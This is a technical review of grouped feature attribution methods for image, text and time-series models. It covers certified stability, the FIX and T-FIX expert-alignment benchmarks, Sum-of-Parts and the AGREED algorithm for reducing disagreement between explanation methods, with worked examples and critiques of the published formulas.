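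Adding a feature to a group affects only the copies that keep it, which are a share λ of the total. A class's probability can change by at most 1 in each of those copies, so its average changes by at most λ. Adding r features can lower the top class by at most λr and raise the runner-up by at most λr. The top class therefore stays on top as long as r is smaller than

(probability of the top class − probability of the runner-up) / (2λ).

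If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1 and λ is ¼, the radius is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, so the certificate covers one added feature. Even if the model is completely confident, the radius can't exceed 1/(2λ), which is 2 in this case. A larger radius requires a smaller λ, which leaves the model with less of the input. The earlier draft of the 2025 paper gives the accuracy under smoothing of a Vision Transformer that classifies images and a RoBERTa model that classifies the emotions in tweets.

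| Share of features kept (λ) | Upper limit on the radius | Vision Transformer accuracy | RoBERTa accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | below 1 | 0.893 | 0.834 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.809 | 0.727 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.663 | 0.398 |

These figures are for whole inputs, but to certify a group, MuS also has to hide some of the group's own features. Xue and colleagues divided their images into 64 patches and usually selected 16, so with λ = ¼ the original model receives about four patches at a time.

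The certificates are conservative because the formula assumes that every added feature hurts the top class and helps the runner-up as much as any feature could in any model, though most features do far less. When Xue and colleagues searched for harmful additions to 250 images, they often found none until they had added up to half of the input. Such a search can miss some, but the gap between its results and the certified radii is very large. With λ = ⅛, about 20% of images met the consistency condition and had a certified radius of at least 1% of the image, according to the researchers' blog, DebugML. A radius of 1% is less than one patch in a grid of 64, which is 1.6% of the image.

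The 2025 method tests the original model directly, so it needs no smoothing and has no built-in limit on the radius, but its guarantee is statistical rather than certain. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be enough in some high-stakes settings, because it offers no protection against an adversary who looks for the worst features to add.

Jin et al. do find mild smoothing useful, with λ of at least 0.5. As with the spam filters, one can write the model as a sum of products of features. A product of k features remains in a smoothed copy only if all k features do, so smoothing multiplies its effect by λᵏ. With λ = 0.8, a single feature keeps 80% of its effect, a pair 64% and a product of five features 33%. They use this to show that if the original model's stability rate is at least 1 − Q, the smoothed model's is at least 1 − λQ, where Q depends on the sizes of the products and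 the distance to the decision boundary.

The formula for Q in the paper's appendix wrongly omits products that combine an added feature with one already in the group, such as "not" times "good". For the group "good", it would incorrectly give a Q of zero and a stability rate of 1. Including the missing products corrects the formula, and the factor λ remains correct because smoothing shrinks each of them by at least that much. Even then, the theorem shows only that smoothing improves a lower bound on the stability rate, not necessarily the rate itself, and it assumes that smoothing leaves the distance to the decision boundary unchanged.

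### Results for images and text

Jin and colleagues tested a Vision Transformer and two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and ResNet18, on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and RoBERTa on 10,653 tweets from six classification tasks. Each feature was a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in a photograph or a token in a tweet. They compared LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, MFABA (a newer gradient-based method), and random scores. The group was always the top 25% of features.

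For images, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, followed by the gradient-based methods and then random groups. For RoBERTa, the methods were harder to tell apart, possibly because tweets are short. In the emotion task, the average tweet has 28 tokens, so a group of seven leaves only 21 to add. For larger radii, the researchers repeated each tweet's last value.

MuS certificates hardly distinguished the methods, and they covered nothing beyond a radius of 1/(2λ), while sampling still gave informative rates at larger radii. On RoBERTa, MuS was competitive with sampling at small radii, but only with λ = ⅛. The comparison somewhat favours sampling, because its certificates allow exceptions and are therefore easier to obtain than certificates that allow none.

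Groups that look alike can have very different stability rates. In one photograph, LIME and SHAP selected largely overlapping patches, but DebugML gives a stability rate at radius 2 of 0.37 for LIME's group and 0.76 for SHAP's. If the groups had 49 of 196 patches, as in the main experiments, and each outside patch either always or never changed the prediction, about 58 of the 147 outside patches would have to change it for LIME's group and about 19 for SHAP's. A single decisive patch therefore can't explain LIME's rate. A likelier explanation is that the model was close to a tie when it received LIME's group, so many different patches could change its prediction. This is one selected example, and it doesn't show that SHAP is generally more stable than LIME.

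Mild smoothing generally raised the stability rate, most clearly for the two ResNets. Jin and colleagues measured this on 200 photographs and 200 longer tweets, using random groups, so the result reflects the models more than any attribution method. In the earlier draft, more smoothing did not always increase stability.

### Stable groups that explain little

The whole input is stable at every radius because there is nothing left to add. Larger groups have an advantage because they leave fewer features to add, and in the earlier draft larger random groups had higher stability rates. The fixed 25% matters because comparisons are fair only between groups of the same size. Xue et al. also tried the reverse approach, adding features in order of their scores until the group met the consistency condition and certain stability requirements, then comparing group sizes. SHAP tended to need the fewest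 features and plain gradients the most, but the differences were too small to be decisive.

Very small groups can be stable too. An image classifier has to predict some class even for a black image, and revealing two of the 196 patches may well leave that prediction unchanged. The empty group would then have a high stability rate at radius 2 even though it explains nothing. The consistency condition excludes the empty group unless the model predicts the same class for the whole image.

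A more serious problem is that an image with three quarters of its patches blacked out may be unlike anything in the training data. Adding a patch can then change the prediction because of the edges it creates against the black rather than because of what it shows. In one of Xue and colleagues' chest X-rays, the predicted probability of pneumonia was 29.56% for the selected group and 50.05% with one more patch, but only 25.50% for the whole image. The whole image also contains the added patch, so the patch's effect depended on which other patches were blacked out.

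Xue and colleagues reduced this problem by training their models further on randomly masked inputs. Jin and colleagues note that the stability rate is sensitive to how the features are masked, and they suggest that transformers tolerate masking better than the ResNets because the transformers were probably trained with it. A high rate may therefore partly reflect a model's tolerance of black squares. Repeating the test with blurred or average-coloured patches would help show how much.

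A good group can also be unstable. In another photograph, adding three patches to LIME's group changed the prediction from "loggerhead sea turtle" to "coral reef". If the photograph shows a turtle on a reef, the added patches may contain evidence for "coral reef", which a group that explains "turtle" need not include.

Stability doesn't require a group to be small, connected or meaningful. If a group is stable at every radius, it stays stable after adding any number of irrelevant features. A mask of evenly spaced single pixels might also be stable. And if an X-ray classifier relies entirely on the hospital's label on the image, the label alone is stable at every radius, though a radiologist would learn nothing about the lungs from it.

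## Comparing ways of grouping: patches, segmentation and expert judgement

Kim and colleagues found that patches beat the groups from modern segmentation tools, even though a segmentation tool can follow the outline of a dog while a grid of patches cuts through it. Their published abstract gives the ranking but no scores. The comparison probably included quickshift, watershed or SAM, because Jin and colleagues cite the paper when they introduce these methods for the FIX benchmark. In that benchmark, patches scored far below SAM on two medical datasets.

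### The built-in advantage of a fixed grid

A fixed grid has the same masks for every image, so it gets a perfect score on any consistency test that only compares masks. Noise doesn't change the grid either, so the grid's IoU is also 1 on a stability test that only compares masks.

The grid is also hard to beat on contiguity, even when total variation replaces the number of components. For example, a patch of 16 by 16 pixels away from the border has a total variation of 64, the lowest possible for a group of 256 pixels there. A strip of 8 by 32 pixels has 80, and a mask that follows a dog's legs and ears has far more for its area. The grid therefore gets ideal results on measures that use only the masks, regardless of the model.

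Grid patches would score poorly on one test that uses only the masks. If we move the image 8 pixels to the right and move the second mask back before comparing, each patch and its counterpart share 8 of the 24 columns they cover together, an IoU of 1/3. A good segmentation of the dog would move with the dog and keep an IoU close to 1.

The objection is weaker if the criteria involve the model. Wong also worked on the stability guarantees of Xue and colleagues, and a grid is not guaranteed to score better on a measure of stability. It might still have a practical advantage, because many Vision Transformers split an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Hiding whole patches leaves the others intact, whereas the edge of a SAM mask cuts through patches and leaves some of them half black. A better score for patches could then reflect how the model processes images rather than how well patches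 explain its predictions.

The criteria can also be defended as necessary conditions. A grouping that breaks into specks, or that changes whenever someone adds noise, is hard to use whatever its other merits, so it is useful to know that a popular segmentation tool has these faults. This defence is reasonable, but it treats the criteria as a minimum standard, and a perfect score then doesn't make a grid better than a segmentation that just passes. Contiguity isn't strictly necessary, as the face detector that needs both eyes shows. Choosing among the groupings that pass requires a test of what the groups contain.

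### How FIXScore works

Jin and colleagues built such a test with specialists in cosmology, psychology and medicine. It starts from a function, ExpertAlign, that rates one group between 0 and 1. For the surgery images and chest X-rays, reference outlines exist, and a group's rating is its IoU with the reference group it matches best:

ExpertAlign(g) = largest value of |g ∩ e| / |g ∪ e| over all expert groups e.

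The other four datasets have no outlines, so each has its own formula for what specialists look for. The rest of the calculation is the same everywhere. A feature's score, FeatureAlign, is the average rating of the groups that contain it, or 0 if no group does. FIXScore is the average over all d features:

FIXScore = (1/d) · [FeatureAlign(1) + … + FeatureAlign(d)].

Experts might divide six features in a row into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, while patches of two features each would divide them into {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. Each outer patch contains two of the three features in an expert group, so its IoU is 2/3. The middle patch shares one feature with each expert group, and its union with either group has four features, so its IoU is 1/4. Four features are in patches with an IoU of 2/3 and two are in the patch with an IoU of 1/4, so the average over the six features is 0.53.

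| Grouping | FIXScore |
|---|---|
| The two expert groups | 1 |
| The two expert groups and one group of everything | 0.75 |
| Three patches of two | 0.53 |
| One group of everything | 0.50 |
| Only {1, 2, 3} | 0.50 |
| Six single features | 0.33 |

Patches that don't follow the expert boundary score only slightly higher than a single group containing every feature. Adding a poor group to two perfect ones lowers the score by a quarter, because each feature's score is now the average of a good rating and a bad one.

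Jin and colleagues prove that the expert groups score 1 if they cover every feature. Without full coverage, adding an uninformative group can raise the score. Suppose the experts outlined only {1, 2, 3} and left the other three features unlabelled. Returning {1, 2, 3} scores 0.5, since the unlabelled features get 0. One group of all six features also scores 0.5. Returning both groups scores 0.625, although the group of all six adds no information. A low FIXScore can therefore mean that the experts labelled little of the image, so the score should be compared with that of the experts' own groups rather than with 1.

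### Surgery images and chest X-rays

The surgery dataset has 1,015 images from operations to remove the gallbladder. Surgeons avoid cutting until they have identified certain structures, because mistaking one for another can lead them to injure the bile duct. The reference groups are the liver, the gallbladder and the hepatocystic triangle (a small area next to the gallbladder). Surgeons outlined all three by hand.

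The X-ray dataset has 28,868 images and the 14 anatomical structures. Jin and colleagues found no dataset with both diagnoses and anatomical outlines, so they used a trained segmentation network, rather than a radiologist, to outline the structures. A high score on X-rays therefore means that the groups match the network's outlines of structures such as the lungs and heart.

The next table gives the average FIXScore for the three image datasets, including the cosmology maps discussed below. "Everything" is a single group containing the whole image, labelled "identity" in the benchmark. Archipelago, the method of Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, merges quickshift segments that interact in a neural network.

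| Grouping | Surgery | Chest X-rays | Cosmology maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.465 | 0.215 | 0.548 |
| Random | 0.108 | 0.043 | 0.551 |
| Patches | 0.033 | 0.100 | 0.556 |
| Quickshift | 0.266 | 0.342 | 0.549 |
| Watershed | 0.281 | 0.145 | 0.559 |
| SAM | 0.364 | 0.315 | 0.552 |
| Clustering | 0.284 | 0.263 | 0.552 |
| Archipelago | 0.327 | 0.215 | 0.554 |

On the medical images, this reverses the result of Kim and colleagues. SAM scored 11 times as high as patches on surgery images and three times as high on X-rays. Resampling the images gave standard deviations of at most 0.01, so the gaps are not due to chance. Jin and colleagues write in their discussion that quickshift beat both patches and watershed on the two medical datasets, but in their results watershed scored slightly higher than quickshift on surgery images.

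On surgery images, treating the whole image as one group gets the best score, 0.465. The whole image contains every expert region, so its IoU with a region is the share of the image that the region covers. The largest reference region therefore fills 46.5% of the image on average. A grouping that contained only a perfect outline of that region would get the same score. In the X-rays, the largest structure covers only about 22% of the image, and quickshift, SAM and clustering all beat the single group.

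Size also explains much of the patches' poor result. If a patch lies entirely inside an organ, its IoU is its area divided by the organ's. In an 8 by 8 grid, each patch covers 1/64 of the image, so a patch inside an organ that covers 46.5% of the image has an IoU of 0.034, even though every pixel in the patch belongs to the right organ. This is close to the 0.033 that patches scored. In a 2 by 2 grid, a patch inside the same organ would have an IoU of 0.54.

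The effect of group size is clearer with random groups, which scored three times as high as patches on surgery images. A random eighth of the pixels, scattered over the whole picture, has an IoU of about 0.11 with a region that covers 46.5% of it. Nobody could interpret such a group, but it is larger than a patch. On X-rays, where the structures are smaller, patches beat random groups. The benchmark does show that a fine grid is a poor substitute for a list of organs, but measuring how much of SAM's lead comes from better boundaries would require comparing it with a grid that has about as many groups.

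### Voids and clusters

Mass maps show how matter is distributed across the sky. Cosmologists use them to estimate Ωm, which describes how much matter the universe contains, and σ8, which describes how unevenly it is spread. Neural networks can predict both numbers from simulated maps, but cosmologists want to know which structures the predictions depend on. They already know that two kinds are important: voids (large regions with little matter) and clusters (small, very dense spots).

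Jin and colleagues count a pixel as void if its value is below 0 and as cluster if it is more than three standard deviations above. All other pixels are neither. If a share v of a group's pixels is void and a share c is cluster, the group's rating is

(v + c) · (1 − H/2),

where H is the entropy of the mix of void and cluster pixels. It is 0 if only one kind is present and 1 if there are equal amounts of both. One published quickshift group is 86.3% void and 0.8% cluster, and its rating is 0.84. Another has 64.9% void and 4.6% cluster, with a rating of 0.57. The article describes the second factor as falling to 0 for an even mix, but the formula makes it ½, and the ratings of the published examples follow the formula.

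The rating doesn't depend on position, so a group that contains every bright spot in the map and nothing else gets a perfect 1 even if it is in many scattered pieces. Such a group would rank among the worst for contiguity.

On these maps, all the methods in the table scored between 0.548 and 0.559. (CRAFT, a method that looks for concepts a network has learned, scored 0.400.) Jin and colleagues suggest that the scores are similar because mass maps are not natural images and because voids and clusters don't cover them completely. The formula explains the similarity more directly. For any partition, the average of v + c over all pixels is the share of void and cluster pixels in the whole map. Only the second factor can differ between partitions, and it is close to 1 almost everywhere because clusters are so rare. If a map is 57% void and 1% cluster, a single group covering the whole map scores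 0.54, and no partition can score above 0.58.

The formula also implies that splitting a group never lowers the score, since splitting can separate voids from clusters and there is no penalty for small groups. A partition of a mass map therefore scores highest when every pixel is its own group, which is the kind of explanation that grouping was meant to replace. It scores lowest when all pixels are in one group, and that grouping does have the lowest score in the table.

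### Polite words, emotions and supernovae

The politeness dataset contains 22,800 snippets of conversation between Wikipedia editors in English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. Psychologists and linguists have lists of words that signal politeness or rudeness, sorted into categories such as gratitude and apology. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists across a category is its centre. A group's rating is the highest average similarity between its words and any one category's centre.

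Single words scored 0.685, phrases 0.635, sentences 0.611 and the whole text 0.607. This order follows from how the score is calculated, so it doesn't support Jin and colleagues' conclusion that individual words appear to be the most expert-aligned features. Suppose "sorry" has a similarity of 0.9 to apology and 0.5 to gratitude, and "thanks" has the reverse. Scored separately, each word gets 0.9 from its own category, but as a group they have to share one category and average 0.7. Splitting a group can never lower the score here either, so for any text, single words do at least as well as phrases, and phrases at least as well as sentences.

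For the Reddit comments, the criterion comes from the circumplex model, which places emotions on a circle whose axes are pleasantness and intensity. The words in a good group lie near the circle and near one another. If S is the words' average distance from the circle and R their average distance from one another, the rating is tanh(exp(−S · R)). For a single word, R = 0, so the rating is tanh(1), or 0.76, which is the maximum, even for a word like "the". Yet the published score for single words is 0.118. The calculation behind the results probably differs from the printed formula, so the emotion scores are hard to interpret.

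In the supernova dataset, the task is to classify objects from simulated telescope measurements of their brightness, taken through several colour filters at irregular times. For astrophysicists, a good group is a stretch of time in which the brightness through some filter follows a straight line and the measurements have few gaps. A group's score is the share of measurements near the fitted line multiplied by the share of time steps with data, for the best filter. Slices of equal length, the counterpart of patches, scored between 0.034 and 0.056. Clustering, which can merge similar segments from different times, scored 0.262. This is the only one of the four datasets without outlines that gives clear evidence against fixed slices, and it agrees with the results from the medical images.

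### Units for experts and units for the model

These ratings don't involve the model. The hospital's label on an X-ray overlaps none of the 14 structures, so a group that isolates the label gets 0 even if the classifier relies on it. Expert alignment is a good guide to whether a radiologist can understand a group, but a classifier may use different units.

*Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (2024) gets its groups from the model, by clustering the classifier's internal representations of the image. It argues that ordinary superpixel algorithms may overlook what matters to the prediction and so make the explanation misleading. In one example, the segmentation has no separate region for a person in the photograph. The photographs come from STL-10, whose ten classes are all animals or vehicles, so the classifier probably didn't need to distinguish the person from the background.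 A human judge would call the person a missing group, but the segmentation may accurately show what the classifier distinguishes. You et al. also get their groups from the model, by learning them during training.

Gong and colleagues chose superpixels because they expected the pixels in each one to lie close together and share texture and meaning. In their removal test, grouping by square patches made plain gradients less faithful, while grouping by superpixels did not. The patches and superpixels were both small and similar in number, so boundaries are a more likely cause of this difference than of the gap between patches and SAM in the FIX benchmark. This is some evidence that boundaries following the image make explanations more faithful to the model, as well as closer to expert judgement.

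### Explanations in prose

When a large language model explains its answer in sentences, there are no masks to rate. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) adapts the benchmark to such explanations. It keeps five of the six FIX datasets and replaces the chest X-rays with two tasks, predicting cardiac arrest from heart recordings and predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) from health records. Each of the seven datasets contributes 100 examples.

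The features are now claims in the explanation, not parts of the input. To grade an explanation, a second language model, GPT-5-mini, first breaks it into claims that each state one fact. It discards claims that the input doesn't support or that don't help explain the answer, which leaves 76.8% on average. It then groups the remaining claims by the expert criterion they relate to. For sepsis, one criterion is that being over 65 increases the risk. Finally, it scores each group 1 if it matches its criterion completely, 0.5 if it matches partially and 0 if it doesn't match.

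"The patient is at risk as they are 72 years old" is a complete match. Saying that a patient is not at risk at 37 is also a complete match, because it applies the same criterion correctly. Saying that a patient is at risk at 64 is only a partial match, because 64 is below the threshold.

Rating claims in groups matters because some criteria require several facts at once. A standard warning sign for sepsis requires at least two symptoms from a list, and an explanation may mention them in separate sentences, neither of which meets the criterion alone. Here the grader forms the groups in order to rate the explanation, whereas FIX rates the groups that a method proposes.

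Each claim gets the highest rating among its groups. Discarded claims and those that match no criterion get 0, and the final score is the average over all claims. Suppose an explanation has four claims. Two belong to a group with a complete match, one belongs to a group with a partial match, and the grader discards the last. The score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.625.

Using the maximum instead of the average affects claims that belong to more than one group. If a claim is in one group rated 1 and another rated 0, the FIX formula would give it 0.5 and T-FIX gives it 1. Havaldar and colleagues reason that a claim which supports at least one criterion already aligns with expert thinking. A vague claim can also benefit, because it receives the full rating of any good group the grader puts it in.

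A larger change is that T-FIX averages only over what the explanation mentions, whereas FIX averages over the whole input and gives 0 to any feature that no group covers. Because T-FIX does not penalize omissions, an explanation that gives only the patient's age can score a perfect 1 even if it omits a dangerous drop in blood pressure. Havaldar and colleagues measured coverage separately, by how evenly the explanations for a dataset drew on the different criteria. Coverage tended to be more even in the datasets with higher scores, but the comparison includes only seven tasks, and their criteria are quite different.

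They tested six language models available in January 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with four styles of prompt. Scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.92 for emotion, from 0.22 to 0.68 for cardiac arrest, and from 0.30 to 0.56 for sepsis. No model was best on every task, and asking for step-by-step reasoning or a series of smaller questions did not reliably help.

An AI research tool drafted each list of criteria from the literature, and specialists then removed errors and added what was missing. Only ten specialists took part across all fields, so a list may reflect the views of very few people. To check the grader, six doctoral students in machine learning annotated 35 explanations, and the specialists reviewed 10 to 20 claims for each dataset. The grader, GPT-5-mini, was also one of the six models under test, so it could have favoured its own explanations, but the top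 and bottom of the ranking stayed largely the same with two other graders.

More accurate models did not consistently give more expert-like explanations. The correlation between accuracy and T-FIX score was small or not statistically significant for most combinations of dataset and prompt, although Havaldar and colleagues calculate that the benchmark was large enough to detect a correlation of 0.3.

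## Comparing attribution methods by the groups they pick out

Methods such as SHAP score every patch of an image but don't group them. An evaluator can still form a group from the highest-scoring patches and test what the model predicts from that group alone. *Sum-of-Parts* (You et al.) uses this conversion to compare 11 attribution methods with its own method, which learns groups during training.

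### Turning scores into a group

The rule keeps the top 20% of the features as one group, which is 39 patches in an image with 196. The classifier receives the group with everything else set to zero, and the error rate is the share of images it then misclassifies. The group's IoU with the outline of the labelled object measures how well the group matches what a person would point to.

The fixed group size limits the IoU. If an object fills half of the image, a group of 20% can't score above 0.4, even if every patch lies on the object. If the object fills a tenth, the limit is 0.5. The method in *From Pixels to Perception* instead sets how much to keep for each image.

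The error rate has a different weakness, because it compares the prediction made from a group with the correct label rather than with the model's original prediction. Suppose a classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf because of the snow around it. A faithful group contains the snow and leads to "wolf", which counts as an error. A group that contains only the dog might lead to "husky" and count as correct, even though it leaves out the snow that caused the original prediction. The two standards agree whenever the original prediction is correct, as it was for about 90% of the photographs in this experiment.

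### Insertion and deletion curves

The 20% cut-off is arbitrary, so You and colleagues also test the whole ranking by inserting and deleting features in order of their scores, as Gong and colleagues did with superpixels. Each test produces a curve of the model's output, and its score is the area under that curve, which is roughly the average output. A good ranking should have a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

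These scores also depend on the model. The next table gives average outputs for spam filters that read ten-word messages. Each average covers all 11 steps, from no words to all ten. Every ranking is perfect, with the relevant words first.

| Filter | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both of two words | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Needs either of two words | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| Needs any one of five words | 0.91 | 0.45 |

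The last filter has the worst deletion score because its output stays at 1 until all five words are gone. You et al. likewise object that the deletion score favours models that use few features, however faithful the explanation is.

### The Sum-of-Parts experiments

Gradient descent can't train the group generator directly because its masks contain only zeros and ones, so a small change in the attention weights usually leaves a mask unchanged. You et al. therefore add a scaling factor based on the attention scores to the training loss. The group selector uses sparsemax, which subtracts the same amount from every raw score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the final scores add up to 1. For example, raw scores of 1, 0.6 and −0.2 become 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

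The experiments used three datasets. ImageNet-S contains photographs with outlined objects, and the classifier was a Vision Transformer. CosmoGrid contains simulated mass maps, from which a convolutional network estimates Ωm and σ8. MultiRC contains questions about short texts, for which the experiments used the language model BERT.

The baselines included three models designed to produce their own explanations. BagNet relies on large patches, FRESH uses attention scores to select a single group, and XDNN has a special architecture that reduces the computation needed for attributions. The other 11 were converted attribution methods. These included FullGrad and AGI, which use gradients, and RISE, which hides random parts of the image and averages the results. Some of the results on ImageNet-S follow.

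| Method | Error | IoU | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-of-Parts | 0.267 | 0.630 | 0.930 | 0.109 |
| SHAP | 0.306 | 0.391 | 0.878 | 0.421 |
| LIME | 0.327 | 0.360 | 0.859 | 0.476 |
| AGI | 0.407 | 0.439 | 0.781 | 0.509 |
| FullGrad | 0.448 | 0.511 | 0.805 | 0.430 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.455 | 0.398 | 0.817 | 0.416 |
| FRESH | 0.537 | 0.464 | 0.759 | 0.417 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.581 | 0.324 | 0.661 | 0.664 |
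| RISE | 0.732 | 0.131 | 0.635 | 0.708 |
| XDNN | 0.871 | 0.332 | 0.251 | 0.210 |

*Sum-of-Parts* did best on all four measures, but the order of the other methods depends on the measure. For example, SHAP's groups led to fewer errors than FullGrad's but matched the objects less well. For the ten converted methods that work with any model, the rankings by error and by IoU have a correlation of 0.61, while the rankings by error and by insertion score have a correlation of 0.95. The second correlation is expected to be high because showing the model the top 20% is one step of the insertion test.

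A group can support the right prediction without matching the object's outline. *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (Somani, 2025) compared heat maps with objects outlined by SAM and found large mismatches. Some heat maps marked only a small, distinctive part of the object, and others marked the background. Somani points out that such a map may still faithfully reflect the model's reasoning. If a classifier recognises zebras by a few stripes, a faithful group will have a low IoU with the zebra.

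Whether SHAP or FullGrad does better depends on both the measure and the dataset. On the cosmology maps, SHAP again had the lower error (0.028 compared with 0.036), and FullGrad's groups again matched known structures better. On MultiRC, FullGrad had the lower error rate (0.396 compared with 0.455), but SHAP's groups overlapped more with the passages that people had marked as relevant (0.135 compared with 0.107).

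XDNN had the second-best deletion score even though it misclassified 87% of the images. Its insertion score was the worst in the experiment, so its outputs were probably low throughout, and low outputs make a deletion curve look good.

### How fair is the comparison?

*Sum-of-Parts* could use up to 20 groups per image, which together can cover all of it, while each converted method had one group covering a fifth of the image. You et al. varied the number of groups and found that performance stopped improving at about five. With two groups, the error rate was 6 percentage points higher than with five, which puts it at about 0.33, slightly worse than SHAP with one group. Much of the lead in accuracy therefore seems to come from the number of groups, and less from how well each is chosen.

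The researchers also limited *Sum-of-Parts*, LIME, SHAP, RISE and some other methods to 20 runs of the model each per image. This equalizes the computation they use, apart from training the group generator, but it puts methods that rely on sampling at a disadvantage. LIME can't reliably estimate 196 patch scores from 20 outputs, and RISE normally averages thousands of random masks. RISE's IoU of 0.131 is about what a random fifth of the patches would score if the object filled 30% of the image.

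On MultiRC, *Sum-of-Parts* and RISE tied for the lowest error rate, 0.366. *Sum-of-Parts* and LIME had almost the same IoU (0.176 and 0.177).

The original image classifier had an error rate of 0.097. Replacing it with *Sum-of-Parts* nearly triples the number of errors, but the new model's group contributions add up exactly to its output. You et al. confirm this with a fidelity test, on which all the self-explaining models score a perfect 0. However, the contributions explain only the new model, not the more accurate classifier it came from.

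The exact sums still make the new model easy to study. On ImageNet-S, 64.9% of the content of its groups lay on objects when it predicted correctly, compared with 57.3% when it was wrong. This fits the researchers' suspicion that reliance on the background causes some of the errors, though images with small objects may simply be harder. On the cosmology maps, voids contributed an average of 50.7% to the estimate of Ωm, and clusters contributed 34.0%.

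### Can the mask give away the answer?

A learned group generator could in principle do the classifying itself. For example, it might recognise a goldfish and encode that label in the pattern of patches it selects. The shape of the mask would then give the answer, even though the patches would look like evidence.

To check for this, You et al. trained a separate convolutional network to predict the label from the masks alone. Its accuracy was no better than chance with masks from *Sum-of-Parts* (0.10%), but reached 13.40% with masks from FullGrad and 10.66% with masks from AGI.

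This is reassuring about *Sum-of-Parts*, but it doesn't show that FullGrad improperly encodes the label in its masks. A mask that follows a giraffe's outline reveals the label because giraffes have a recognisable shape. Achieving a high IoU therefore partly conflicts with keeping the mask uninformative about the label, so it is surprising that *Sum-of-Parts* did best at both. One possible reason is that outlines made of patches are coarse. Another is that the network missed information in the masks, which is why the researchers also tried two other kinds of network.

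### Where disagreements come from

According to *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed had come across disagreement between attribution methods in their daily work. In 86% of responses to a user study, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, Gabriel Laberge and Ola Ahmad trace the problem to interactions between groups. They write the model as a functional decomposition, which is a sum of a constant, the effects of single features, and interactions among two or more features. The sums of products used for the spam filters are a simple case. Once the features are grouped, each interaction involves features from either one group or several.

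All the methods compared give a group full credit for the effects inside it, but they differ in how much credit they give it for an interaction it shares with other groups. ArchAttribute, the scoring step of Archipelago, adds a group to a blank input and so gives it none. Occlusion removes a group from the full input and so gives it all of the interaction. SHAP divides the interaction equally among the groups involved. LIME and RISE use a rule similar to the Banzhaf value, another way of sharing credit from game theory. For an interaction among three groups, the Banzhaf value would give each group a quarter and leave a quarter unassigned.

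For example, suppose all four features equal 1 in the model

3x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + 2x₄,

which outputs 6. If missing features are set to zero, the methods give the following scores, listed in the order of the groups.

| Groups | ArchAttribute | SHAP | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 1½, 2, ½, 2 | 3, 4, 1, 2 |
| {1, 2}, {3}, {4} | 3, 0, 2 | 3½, ½, 2 | 4, 1, 2 |
| {1, 2, 3}, {4} | 4, 2 | 4, 2 | 4, 2 |

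In the last row, no interaction involves more than one group, so the methods have nothing to divide between groups and give the same explanation. Laberge and Ahmad prove that this holds generally, and that the shared explanation is the best possible under every faithfulness metric they consider, so the metrics no longer favor different explanations.

Their algorithm, AGREED, looks for such groups. It starts with single columns or small patches and finds the group for which ArchAttribute and occlusion differ most. Then it merges that group with the one it interacts with most strongly, and repeats. In a simplified version applied to the example, the squared differences for the four features are 9, 16, 1 and 0. The algorithm picks feature 2 and merges it with feature 1, because their interaction has size 3, compared with 1 for features 2 and 3. The total squared difference falls from 26 to 2,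 and one more merge brings it to 0. For tabular data, partial dependence, which averages the model's output over the other columns, replaces ArchAttribute, and permutation importance replaces occlusion.

Laberge and Ahmad tested AGREED on artificial data with known groups. It recovered those groups, as did two earlier algorithms. On a marketing dataset, merging columns generally reduced the disagreement among partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance, although the algorithm never used SHAP to choose the groups. The effect was clearer for a model built mostly from pairwise interactions than for deep decision trees. In tests of three networks on MiniImageNet, a small collection of photographs, AGREED's groups led to less disagreement than quickshift segments or square patches of the same average size.

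### What agreement leaves out

A single group containing every feature has no interactions with other groups, so all the methods agree on it perfectly. The user therefore has to choose a number of groups or a level of disagreement at which to stop merging. An explanation with larger groups shows less about what happens inside them. The researchers end their slides by asking how to interpret a group's contribution.

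For images, AGREED merges only neighbouring patches, so its groups stay connected. If a face detector needs both eyes, AGREED can put them in one group only by including the patches between them.

Methods can also agree about one input by coincidence. In the three-feature vote, merging A and B leaves three interactions with C, whose effects are 1, 1 and −2. These effects cancel, so ArchAttribute, SHAP and occlusion all assign 1 to the pair and 0 to C, even though C interacts with the pair.

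*GRANITE* (2026) shows that statistical dependence between features can also make explanations differ, even when the model has no interactions. The two versions of SHAP disagreed about the model 2x₁ because its features were dependent and each version filled in missing columns differently. The proof from Laberge and Ahmad applies to methods that handle missing features in the same way.

*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge et al., 2024) divides the data instead of merging features. It uses a decision tree to split the inputs into regions where the model is nearly a sum of separate feature effects. In a toy example, the features are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the model outputs x₀ if x₁ is at least 0 and x₂ otherwise. The average output is 0 whatever the value of x₁, so partial dependence gives x₁ no importance. But shuffling x₁ switches the output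 between x₀ and x₂ half of the time, which produces an average squared change of 1/3, as large as the variance of the output. If the data is split at x₁ = 0, the model is x₀ on one side and x₂ on the other, and the methods agree. Merging x₀, x₁ and x₂ would also end the disagreement, but it would hide this rule.

### Changing the segments under LIME

The number of segments affects how reliable LIME's scores are. With 100 segments, LIME estimates 100 coefficients, so the same number of samples yields noisier scores than with ten. LIME also gives less weight to samples that differ more from the original image. In the formula in *Beyond Pixels*, the weight depends on how many segments are switched off, so switching off 40% of the image counts as a larger change when the segments are smaller, unless the user adjusts the formula's width.

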